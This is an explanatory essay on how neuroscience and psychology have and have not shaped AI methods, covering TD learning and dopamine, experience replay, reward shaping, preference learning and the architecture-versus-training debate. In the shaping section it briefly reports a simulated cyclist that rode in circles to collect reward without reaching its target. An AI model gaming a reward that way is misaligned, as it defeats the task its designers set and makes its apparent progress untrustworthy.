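Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release across large areas of the brain. Around 1990, Wolfram Schultz and others recorded from these neurons while monkeys worked for apple or juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the reward arrived. In one task, after a monkey had learned to reach into a box when its door opened, 77% of the neurons responded to the door opening and not to the food. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment the juice was due.

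*A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) explained these results with the existing theory of TD learning. In the worked example, the fully trained animal has an error of 0 when the juice arrives as predicted and −1 when it does not. Nothing predicts the light, so it produces a positive error of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) simulated the error signal throughout training and found the same shift from reward to cue.

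Montague recalled that journals rejected the earlier study seven times, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports. The idea then became one of the best-known theories in neuroscience. Sutton called the parallel "the biggest interaction between engineering and biology" in *A Rewarding Line of Work* (Communications of the ACM).

The match is good evidence of convergence, because the experimenters made their recordings before anyone explained them with TD learning. But it is not a complete coincidence, because Sutton and Barto had tried to capture how animals learn. If dopamine neurons help to produce that learning, a good model of the behaviour should resemble their activity.

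The theory also has gaps. To get the timing of the missing juice right, the model uses a separate signal for every moment since the light came on, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps such a record. Recordings alone also cannot show that dopamine causes learning. In a 2013 blocking experiment, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored. But in 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported dopamine signals in mice that fitted a different rule better, one that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. Whichever rule is correct, the TD algorithm was in use before neuroscientists applied it to dopamine.

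### Predicting a range of rewards

Something similar happened with distributional reinforcement learning. Ordinary TD learning predicts an average. If a lever gives 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability, the prediction settles around 5, even though the lever never gives 5. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos instead had their program estimate a probability for each of 51 possible reward totals. They justified this with mathematics and better scores on Atari video games. Mathematicians had studied such distributions since the 1970s, but this paper made them popular in deep learning.

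A brain could get a similar result from many simple predictors. Suppose one predictor raises its prediction three times as readily as it lowers it. With the 0-or-10 lever, it settles at 7.5, where the upward adjustment, 3 × (10 − 7.5), equals the downward one, 7.5 − 0. A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, predictors with many different biases describe the whole range of rewards.

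Dabney, by then working with neuroscientists at DeepMind and Harvard, looked for this in dopamine neurons. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney et al., 2020) reanalysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. If every neuron used the same average, they should all switch from firing less than usual to firing more at about the same amount of liquid. The neurons switched at different amounts, and those that responded more steeply to good surprises tended to switch at higher amounts, as the theory requires. Random differences between neurons would not by themselves explain that link.

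The prediction was specific and could have failed, so it is better evidence than a resemblance noticed in passing. It is also evidence about the brain. The engineers already had a working algorithm.

### Experience replay and its changing origin

Experience replay is a good example of an engineering idea that people later attributed to biology. A program that uses it stores its experiences, each made up of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and learns from them repeatedly.

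Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992) compared it with other ways to speed up learning. Lin's reasons were practical. Using an experience once and throwing it away is wasteful, especially if the experience is rare or, for a robot, involves damage. Replay also spreads credit for a reward back to earlier actions more quickly.

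DeepMind made replay famous with a program that learned Atari games from screen pixels. In the 2013 preprint *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues credited Lin and gave statistical reasons for using replay. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and training on them in order can push the weights too far in one direction. Drawing old experiences at random breaks up these correlations.

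The 2015 version in Nature, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, gave the same statistical reasons for replay but called it "biologically inspired". It still cited Lin, and added research on the hippocampus, which reactivates patterns of activity from recent experience while an animal rests. The method had no new biological features, but Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus, had joined as authors.

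Other writers then repeated the new version. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* that research on the hippocampus and neocortex had inspired networks with experience replay, and cited the Nature paper. MIT's Picower Institute reported that Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's head of neuroscience, had said that studies of replay in rats by Matthew Wilson, a Picower researcher, directly influenced such algorithms.

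The dates don't fit this account well. Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their best-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats in 1994, two years after Lin's paper. A smaller study from 1989 had already found that neurons active while a rat explored were more active during its later sleep, so Lin could have borrowed the idea, but Lin's reasoning doesn't depend on that finding. James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published the theory of the hippocampus that DeepMind cited in 1995, and even that theory drew on the tendency of artificial networks to forget old lessons when they learn new ones.

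In the Nature paper's ablation, the program scored about 317 in the game Breakout with replay and 10 without it. Replay helped partly because it presented experiences in random order, which is where it least resembles the brain. The hippocampus tends to replay stretches of experience in sequence, sometimes backwards. The basic method was attributed to biology only later. Botvinick's claim is more plausible for later refinements. Tom Schaul and colleagues, for instance, discussed the hippocampus in 2015 when they introduced a version that replays surprising experiences more often, although they also built on an earlier engineering method.

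### Shaping and curricula

Animal trainers influenced the schedule of training more openly. B. F. Skinner taught pigeons complicated tricks by rewarding rough attempts first and then only better ones, a method he called shaping. Engineers adopted the word for extra rewards that guide a program towards a distant goal.

They soon found that programs could collect such rewards without completing the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist and rewarded it for riding towards a target. They did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on every lap. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general solution in 1999. They gave each situation a score, Φ, and set the extra reward to γΦ(next) − Φ(now). If Φ measures closeness to the target and γ is 1, each metre gained adds 1 and each metre lost subtracts 1, so a full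 circle earns nothing. They proved that bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is best. This solution came from mathematics, although the term for such rewards, "shaping", came from psychology.

Curriculum learning applies the same idea to the order of examples. *Curriculum Learning* (2009), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, starts from the observation that people and animals learn better when examples go from simple to complex. It cites Skinner's shaping and a 1993 study by Jeffrey Elman, whose network learned the grammar of complex sentences only if it started with simple ones or with a limited memory. It also draws on a mathematical technique that solves a smoothed version of a problem before the real one. In one experiment, networks classified shapes better if they were trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes.

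The inspiration here is loose but well documented, and the benefit is less reliable than the comparison with schooling suggests. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to reproduce Elman's advantage in 1999. Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur trained thousands of networks on images for *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021) and found that easy-first, hard-first and random orders did about equally well under normal conditions. Easy-first helped when training time was short or the labels were noisy.

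Makers of language models do control the order of training data, often for other reasons. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) describes giving more weight to high-quality text near the end of training and lengthening the passages in six stages. Meta delayed the long passages because the computation that attention requires grows quickly with length.

### Learning from human preferences

Many goals are hard to write down as a reward, even though people can easily recognise when they have been met. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues addressed this by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A network called a reward model learned to predict the answers, and its output served as the reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone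 had earlier built a system that learned from people's direct approval or disapproval. Their method was closer to animal training, and they used the word "shaping" to describe it.

The reward model uses the sigmoid function to turn scores into probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If they choose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Christiano and colleagues credited this formula to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and noted that it is a special case of a rule from the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They also compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Psychology contributed here too, through the measurement of human judgement rather than theories of learning or the brain.

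OpenAI used the method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model. The learning algorithm included a network that predicted future reward, and it used TD errors to measure whether each word had turned out better or worse than expected.

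Later methods often leave that part out. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Meta used for Llama 3, adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model or any trial and error. DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 model trained to reason, learned by trial and error, largely from automatic checks of its answers to mathematical and programming problems. For each problem it produced a group of answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If two of four answers are right and score 1 each, while the others score 0, the average is 0.5, so the right answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. That average replaces the learned prediction of future reward, so training doesn't use the TD error, which neuroscientists had found useful for explaining dopamine.

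## How large has the influence been overall, and who disputes it?

The histories of individual methods don't settle how much the study of brains has influenced AI as a whole. Researchers have tried to measure this influence by counting citations, but they disagree about what the counts mean. The disagreement matters in practice because some of the people who think the influence is large want governments to fund brain research as a way to improve AI.

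### What the citation counts show

In October 2026, Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, discussed a citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*. The analysis found that the link between neuroscience and AI is real and growing, but narrow. Most of what neuroscientists borrow from AI is tools, and much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts.

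LFADS, which David Sussillo and colleagues published in 2018, is a good example of a tool. It trains a recurrent network to reproduce recorded spikes, and so estimates the smoother pattern of activity behind one noisy recording. A neuroscientist can use it without believing that the brain works the same way. The classical concepts presumably include ideas like the receptive field and Hebb's rule, which are more than seventy years old. The influence of 1940s neuroscience is poor evidence that this year's recordings will help engineers, which matters to anyone deciding what to fund. Duarte concludes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

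In a 2019 study, *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Morgan Frank and colleagues traced AI's citations back to 1950. Early AI papers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. Frank and colleagues were studying whether the social sciences were keeping up with AI, so their results are only indirect evidence of neuroscience's influence.

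The choice of papers can also distort the results. *A bibliometric analysis of studies on artificial intelligence in neuroscience* lists the ten most cited publications in its field. The 2017 review by Hassabis and colleagues comes fifth, with 715 citations, but the list also includes a review of deep learning for scientists who study water resources.

Even a perfect selection would not make citations a reliable measure of influence, because authors cite works they did not use and leave out works they did. Von Neumann's 1945 computer design owed little to neuroscience, but a citation count would give neuroscience all the credit. A count of direct citations would also miss Hubel and Wiesel's influence on LeCun's second network of 1989, which came through Fukushima's work.

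The Transmitter published two replies to Duarte. One argues that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint, whatever their share of the total. If such papers rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 1,000 out of 50,000, their number would grow tenfold while their share fell from 10% to 2%. The number is a fair measure of how much brain-inspired work exists, but the share is more relevant to whether AI depends on that work. Either measure could still understate the importance of a few influential papers.

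The same reply points out that many design choices in current AI tools parallel "purported properties of the brain". Parallels alone do not show influence, because layer normalisation and attention both resemble something in the brain and neither came from neuroscience.

The other reply argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. This is less quantitative, as the reply concedes, but it addresses second-hand influence, because people can pass on ideas in conversation or teaching without leaving a citation.

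### The people who moved between the fields

NeurIPS, now one of the largest AI conferences, began as a meeting place for people who studied biological and artificial networks. The first meeting, in Denver in 1987, produced about 90 papers, some on engineering problems and others on real nervous systems. By 2025 the conference was accepting more than 5,000 papers a year, mostly on machine learning. Zador and the neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget helped found a separate conference, COSYNE, for computational neuroscience. At its twentieth anniversary, they joined a panel on how their field relates to AI (Brain Inspired, *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel*, 2024).

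John Hopfield, for example, drew ideas from more than one field. He was a physicist who had moved into biology, and in 1982 he described a network that works as a memory. Its units are either on (+1) or off (−1). To store the pattern (+1, −1, +1), the network gives each pair of units a weight equal to the product of their values. The weight is +1 between the first and third units and −1 between the second unit and each of the others. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1), the second unit receives a total of −2 and switches off, which restores the pattern.

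The weights in Hopfield's network follow a version of Hebb's rule, but his explanation of why the network settles came from physics, where the atoms in a magnet flip until they reach a state of low energy. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* describes early neural network research as driven by curiosity and inspired more by real brains than by computers and their applications. Hopfield's network fits that description, though he needed physics to make it work.

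Hinton studied psychology at Cambridge, and in 1998 he became the first director of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. Peter Dayan, who had helped explain dopamine with TD learning, later ran it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at the unit and founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Hassabis had already worked on a 2007 study showing that people with damage to the hippocampus struggle both to remember old scenes and to imagine new ones.

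These connections show that ideas could have travelled easily, but not which ones did. DeepMind's record is mixed. Its researchers linked experience replay to the hippocampus only after the technique had been invented. They have a better case for biological influence on elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks, because they drew on evidence that the brain stabilises synapses after learning. AlphaGo, the program that made DeepMind famous by beating a champion at Go, combined convolutional networks and reinforcement learning with tree search, a technique from game-playing programs.

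Sussillo's career shows that people can carry ideas both ways between neuroscience and AI. He is a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and has an appointment at Stanford. The Transmitter's interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), presents AI as likely to help neuroscience in the short term and neuroscience as possibly helping AI in the long term. LFADS, for example, brought machine-learning methods into neuroscience. Counting such careers would therefore show how closely the fields are connected, but not which has influenced the other more.

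### The case for looking to the brain

Hassabis, Kumaran, Summerfield and Botvinick made the best-known case for using neuroscience to guide AI research in their 2017 review. They argued that few of the many possible designs for an intelligent machine are likely to work, and that studying the human brain should narrow the search because it is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. They also argued that finding that the brain uses an existing algorithm gives engineers a reason to persist with it even when early results disappoint.

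The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Hassabis and colleagues were interested in the problem and the procedure. They did not want engineers to copy circuits, and they treated biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement. This makes their position easier to defend, but it also makes the brain's influence harder to detect, because a procedure without its biological details can look like ordinary mathematics.

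The proof of possibility was more useful in 2017 than it is today, because engineers now have capable general-purpose systems of their own to study. The brain is still far more efficient. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. That much electricity would power one brain for roughly 285,000 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a trained model can serve millions of people and the brain's figure leaves out the evolution that shaped it before birth.

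In a white paper first released in 2022, *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador and 26 co-authors had already proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one at skills such as building a dam or jumping through trees. They reasoned that these skills took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while language took very little time, so the skills animals share are probably the harder part of intelligence.

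In the 2026 paper, which came out of a National Science Foundation workshop, Zador and colleagues name three weaknesses of current AI. It acts poorly in the physical world, it generally stops learning once training ends, and it uses too much energy and data. They describe a biological solution to each. For example, a reflex steadies our gaze about 10 milliseconds after the head moves, too fast for the cortex to take part. When someone puts on new glasses, the reflex becomes slightly wrong, and the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days before passing the correction to a faster circuit. A robot could similarly have quick, provably safe responses in its lowest layer of control and slower learning in the layers above.

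These weaknesses are real, but they don't show that the remedy must come from neuroscience. Zador and colleagues write that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had already shown robots tidying kitchens in homes that were not in their training data, though not reliably. Its model, π0.5, was a transformer trained on a large mixture of data, the approach the NeuroAI researchers expect to reach its limits.

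The white paper also started an argument about whether this view was losing support. One commenter on the LessWrong post *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda* objected that a view can become less popular even if 27 people hold it. The reply was that the 27 included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and senior DeepMind staff, who could steer research in that direction. LeCun's support was evidently not enough to change what Meta built, since it went on to build its Llama language models as transformers. He left in late 2025 to start a company.

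Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet with Hinton and later co-founded OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that good research ideas combine beauty, simplicity and "correct inspiration from the brain". By "correct" he meant picking out what is fundamental. He said the brain's folds probably don't matter, but neurons probably do because there are so many of them. His other examples of fundamental features included changing the connections between neurons through a local rule, and learning from experience.

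Numbers alone are a weak test, since the brain also has a vast number of glial cells, which hardly any artificial network includes. Sutskever's examples are all decades old, which fits Duarte's finding about classical concepts. But he also described a use for the brain that citation counts would not record. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong or the program has a bug, and Sutskever said that a firm belief about how things should work helps him carry on.

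### The case for engineering

The strongest evidence against a large influence is how much AI improved without new biology. AlexNet was recognisably a descendant of the network that LeCun's group trained in 1989, but it had roughly 6,000 times as many parameters and learned from about 165 times as many images. Later networks dropped AlexNet's local response normalisation, the part its designers had linked to real neurons. Sutton drew on cases like this for his "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods with more computing power usually work best.

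Others doubt that neuroscience has much to offer yet. The statistician Michael Jordan told IEEE Spectrum in 2014 that nobody really knew how learning takes place in the brain, or whether changes in the strength of synapses explain it. Engineers who try to copy the brain may therefore be copying an unproven theory of how it works. Gershman thinks that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience, and Buonomano wrote in The Transmitter that AI's recent move away from neuroscience is likely to continue.

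*Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020) described a mismatch that could make this worse. Advances such as reinforcement learning seemed closer to psychology and cognitive neuroscience, which describe brain function fairly abstractly, while neuroscience was concentrating on detailed mechanisms. More precise recordings may not help an engineer who needs to know what a mechanism is for.

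The case for engineering does not easily explain why researchers had a neural network to enlarge. According to Physics Today, the most famous AI system of 2011 was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* using programmed rules for language, retrieval and reasoning. Many researchers thought that was the way to build practical AI. Hinton and others kept working on neural networks partly because they took the brain as evidence that such networks could work. If they had given up, engineers in 2012 might have had no good neural network to run on their much faster computers.

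### Birds and aeroplanes

People who oppose copying the brain often point out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and began to use wind tunnels and learn about aerodynamics. LeCun's favourite cautionary example is Clément Ader, a French engineer who copied a bat's wings without knowing which of their features mattered. His steam-powered aeroplane of 1897 failed its trials.

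But the pioneers did study birds. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who examined the wings of storks, published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889, with measurements of the lift that curved surfaces produce. The Wrights relied on his figures for their early gliders, which produced much less lift than they expected. They had calculated it as

lift = k × area × speed² × C

where C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. The usual value of k was 0.005 (for square feet, miles per hour and pounds), and it went back to John Smeaton's work on windmills in the eighteenth century. The Wrights' own measurements suggested about 0.0033. For a wing of 290 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, that cuts the expected lift from 290 pounds to 191. When they tested small wings in a wind tunnel, they found that Lilienthal's figures were roughly right. The bad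 number had come from engineering, and the bird enthusiast's numbers were sound, but it took a wind tunnel to find this out.

Birds may also have helped the Wrights with control. In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wrights' gliders balanced by twisting theirs. But in 1941 Orville Wright said he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He said they had worked out the principles and then looked to see whether birds used them. He compared this to watching a magician, whose trick is easy to spot once you know it. Wilbur's letter is much closer to the events, but he had already tried twisting the wings of a kite in 1899, so the letter doesn't settle whether he saw the method in birds before he thought of it.

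Orville's version closely matches the way Hassabis and colleagues wanted to use the brain as a check. It also supports Gershman's point that an observer needs a theory to know what to look for. The history of flight is a poor argument for ignoring nature, because the pioneers either learned from birds or compared their ideas with them. They left out flapping because a propeller could provide the thrust.

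AI researchers most need to know which features of the brain are essential to intelligence, as a wing's curve is to flight, and which are incidental, like feathers. The comparison with flight is least helpful on this question. The Wrights had an equation for lift and could measure each term. AI researchers can measure a program's performance, but they have no comparable theory of intelligence. This makes it risky to copy a feature of the brain, as LeCun warns, and equally risky to dismiss one.

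### What each side stands to gain

Advocates of NeuroAI have an interest in funding, which they state openly. Zador and colleagues ask for training programmes, access to hardware and support for academic research, and write that supporting NeuroAI "is supporting the future of the field." Some of the history in their paper is wrong in ways that support its case for funding. They write that each major leap came from a specific neuroscience finding, and they include TD learning, although the same passage acknowledges that Sutton and Barto had developed it independently of the dopamine recordings. They also write that the major architectures came from academic research and that industry only scaled them up, but Fukushima worked for a broadcaster, LeCun's group worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and Google researchers designed the transformer.

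In 2024 Zador told an interviewer that transformers were almost a counterexample to NeuroAI. Two years later, the paper on which he is first author credited their attention mechanisms to a principle of the cortex. He may have changed his mind, and a paper with more than thirty authors is bound to involve compromise. Still, the interview is better evidence of what he thinks about transformers, because the admission went against his interests.

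*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the workshop's longer report, is more candid about the field's weaknesses. It lists among them that most AI researchers "do not care about neuroscience" and that NeuroAI has too few success stories, or too few visible ones. One participant, Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that people had long been able to find some justification for "toy ideas" about cognition in the brain's complexity. The report also describes academic researchers as unable to compete with industry for money and equipment, which helps explain why they feel a need to make their case.

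Such cases have attracted money before. In 2016 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began MICrONS, a programme of about $100 million to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the cortex. Its best-known result is a detailed map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, published in 2025. The map is a major achievement in neuroscience, but it has not yet had a comparable effect on AI.

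Prestige is also at stake, as the 2024 Nobel prizes showed. Hopfield and Hinton won the physics prize for their work on neural networks, and Hassabis shared the chemistry prize for predicting protein structures. In an editorial in *Biological Cybernetics*, Fellous et al. (2024) presented the two awards as unprecedented recognition for computational neuroscience and AI, while *Physics Today* emphasised the physics. Both views reflect real influences on Hopfield, but the protein work provides little evidence about the value of studying brains.

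Comparisons with the brain have attracted publicity since the beginning. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy, which funded Rosenblatt's perceptron, expected it to lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. LeCun complained to IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that saying deep learning works "just like the brain" gives it an aura of magic and leads to hype. The label "brain-inspired" is also so vague that it is hard to disprove. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (2026) points out that a "brain-inspired" program could be imitating parts of the brain with very different jobs, such as the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, or the part of the cortex that processes simple visual features.

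Engineers and AI companies have interests too. A company raising money for data centres benefits if investors believe that progress depends on computing power, and engineers get more credit if their ideas did not come from neuroscience. There is less evidence that these interests have shaped what they say about history. DeepMind's Atari paper and the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were biased the other way. Both appeared in Nature, a journal for scientists in all fields, and gave biology more credit than the original technical papers had.

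## Is biology a weaker guide to architecture than to training?

Some researchers who want AI research to draw on the brain now advise engineers to focus more on what brains learn from and less on how they are wired. This advice rests on the claims that architecture matters less than training, so help with it is worth less, and that engineers can learn more from biology about objectives, rewards and experience than about wiring. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if architecture mattered enormously but the brain's wiring suited only living tissue, engineers should work hard on architecture without using the brain as a guide.

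### Old image networks with new training

New designs for image recognition often arrive together with new training techniques, which makes it hard to tell which of the two improved the results. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two by going back to the residual networks of 2015. They improved the training of a 200-layer network step by step and changed its architecture only at the end. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

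| Change | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Original training | 79.0% |
| Smoother reduction of the step size | 79.3% |
| 350 passes through the images instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Averaging the weights over time | 79.1% |
| Labels treated as slightly uncertain | 80.4% |
| Skipping random layers | 80.6% |
| Random distortions of the images | 81.0% |
| Dropout before the output | 80.7% |
| Weaker weight decay | 82.2% |
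| Two small changes to the architecture | 83.4% |

Training accounts for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained. The techniques also depend on one another. Dropout and weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, both limit overfitting. Adding dropout while weight decay was strong made the network worse, and weakening the decay then gave the largest gain in the list.

The comparison included only two minor changes to the architecture, so it can't show that architecture in general matters less than training. Skip connections alone had cut the error of He and colleagues' 34-layer network by 3.5 percentage points. The result is also weak evidence that biology is a good guide to training, because most of these training techniques came from engineering. Only dropout has a well-documented biological history, and it didn't help until the weight decay was reduced.

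Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from 75.3% to 80.4% by changing only how it was trained. A 152-layer network with older training scores 78.3%, so better training helped more than a hundred extra layers. But when Wightman and his colleagues gave several networks the same new training, the 18-layer one scored 71.5% and the 152-layer one 82.0%, so this part of the architecture made a difference of more than ten points. Bello and colleagues treat size as a separate category, which makes architecture look less important than it does under the usual definition, which includes the number of layers.

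Wightman and colleagues also compared the 50-layer network with an image transformer with about as many parameters. They developed the best training method they could for each network, then trained both networks with each method.

| Network | Training tuned for the residual network | Training tuned for the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Transformer | 79.6% | 80.4% |

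Someone who used only one of these training methods would pick the wrong network half the time. Training both networks in the same way favours whichever one the method suits. How much architecture contributes depends on the training, so there may be no general answer.

### Convolution and attention at large scale

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. When these networks began to replace convolutional ones after 2020, many researchers concluded that attention was the better architecture for large amounts of data. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) challenged this by modernising a residual network, one design decision at a time, until it competed well with transformers. Newer training methods raised the network's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and changes to its layout then raised it to about 82%. Architecture therefore contributed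 slightly more than training in this experiment, although the final network still used convolution.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, they trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and then adapted them to ImageNet. The table compares their largest network with three transformers that other researchers had trained on about 3 billion images. It gives computing time in thousands of core-hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' time on the newer chip and their own network's time on the older one.

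| Network | Accuracy | Cost on newer chip (TPU-v4) | Cost on older chip (TPU-v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 110 | 250 |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 90.2% | 120 | 210 |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 90.3% | 130 | 230 |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 90.45% | 280 | over 500 |

(The paper prints the convolutional network's cost on the older chip as 250 core-hours, an obvious slip for 250,000.)

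The accuracies are almost identical. The best earlier result for this family of convolutional networks without the extra images was 86.8%, so the extra data and computation made far more difference than the choice between convolution and attention. Smith and colleagues concluded that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model.

The paper defines "sensibly designed" in a footnote as being expressive enough and having stable gradients. Rectifiers, normalisation, skip connections and the LSTM's gates all helped networks meet this demanding condition, and before them a deep network could not make good use of more data. For image recognition, the claim that training matters more than architecture seems right for architectures that already train well, but it was wrong for most of the field's history.

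### What makes a network resemble the visual cortex

Neuroscientists studying architecture ask a different question, whether a network represents pictures as the brain does. They show the same pictures to a network and to a person in a brain scanner, fit a formula that predicts the brain's responses from the network's activity, and test the formula on new pictures. Accurate predictions show that the network does represent pictures as the brain does to some extent, but not that it is useful.

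Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 networks in this way in 2024. When they held other factors constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in the human visual cortex about equally well. The training images made the largest difference. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) summarises other studies as finding that data and objective often matter more than architecture.

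Mahner and colleagues studied 162 networks, most of them from Conwell's set. They broke down each network's judgements of which pictures are alike into 50 dimensions, such as how animal-like an object is, and measured how often each dimension recurred in the other networks. Among 64 networks trained on the same images for the same task, the type of architecture had no statistically significant effect. Architecture explained about 7% of the variation, but the data are compatible with anything from 0% to 29%.

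The objective had a clearer effect in one of their comparisons, which used 25 networks with the same layout and training images but different tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more in common with other networks than did those trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture. But no single factor explained the shared dimensions across all the networks. Networks with more shared dimensions also better predicted monkeys' neurons and people's judgements of similarity. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had found the same pattern in human brain scans, where the parts of a network that best matched the brain were those that networks of very different designs had in common. This further convergence suggests that copying the brain's layout is not necessary to get representations like the brain's.

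Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found evidence that architecture matters by testing untrained networks. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they gave dozens of very wide networks random weights and compared them with brain recordings from monkeys and people. Some convolutional networks matched the brain almost as well as classic trained ones. In these networks, each layer had fewer positions and many more features than the one before. The same changes did little for transformers or fully connected networks.

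This result is compatible with Conwell's because he mostly compared trained networks, and training can make up for a layout that begins with little resemblance to the cortex. A convolutional layout provides much of the resemblance to the visual cortex, but recognising things still takes training. Kazemian's best untrained network classified scenes far worse than a trained AlexNet, which matters more to an engineer.

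### Where language models got their efficiency

The evidence from language models is much better for architecture. Researchers often measure progress by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. If an LSTM needs 100 units of computation to reach a given accuracy and a transformer needs 10, the gain is tenfold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that methods became roughly 20,000 times more efficient over about nine years and that the transformer accounted for a factor of seven. Because gains multiply, a fair split compares their logarithms, which gives the transformer about 20% of the progress (log 7 / log 20,000). The other 80% would then have come from many other improvements.

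Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested those improvements by removing them one at a time from a small transformer. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they gave a 7.9-fold gain in small networks, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains and far short of thousands-fold progress.

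Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. At one level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. This happens when two methods improve at different rates as computation increases. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁰⁸ for LSTMs and C⁻⁰·¹⁰ for transformers, where C is the amount of computation. To match a transformer that uses computation C, an LSTM then needs computation in proportion to C^(0.10/0.08), or C¹·²⁵. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C⁰·²⁵, so it becomes ten times larger when computation increases 10,000 times.

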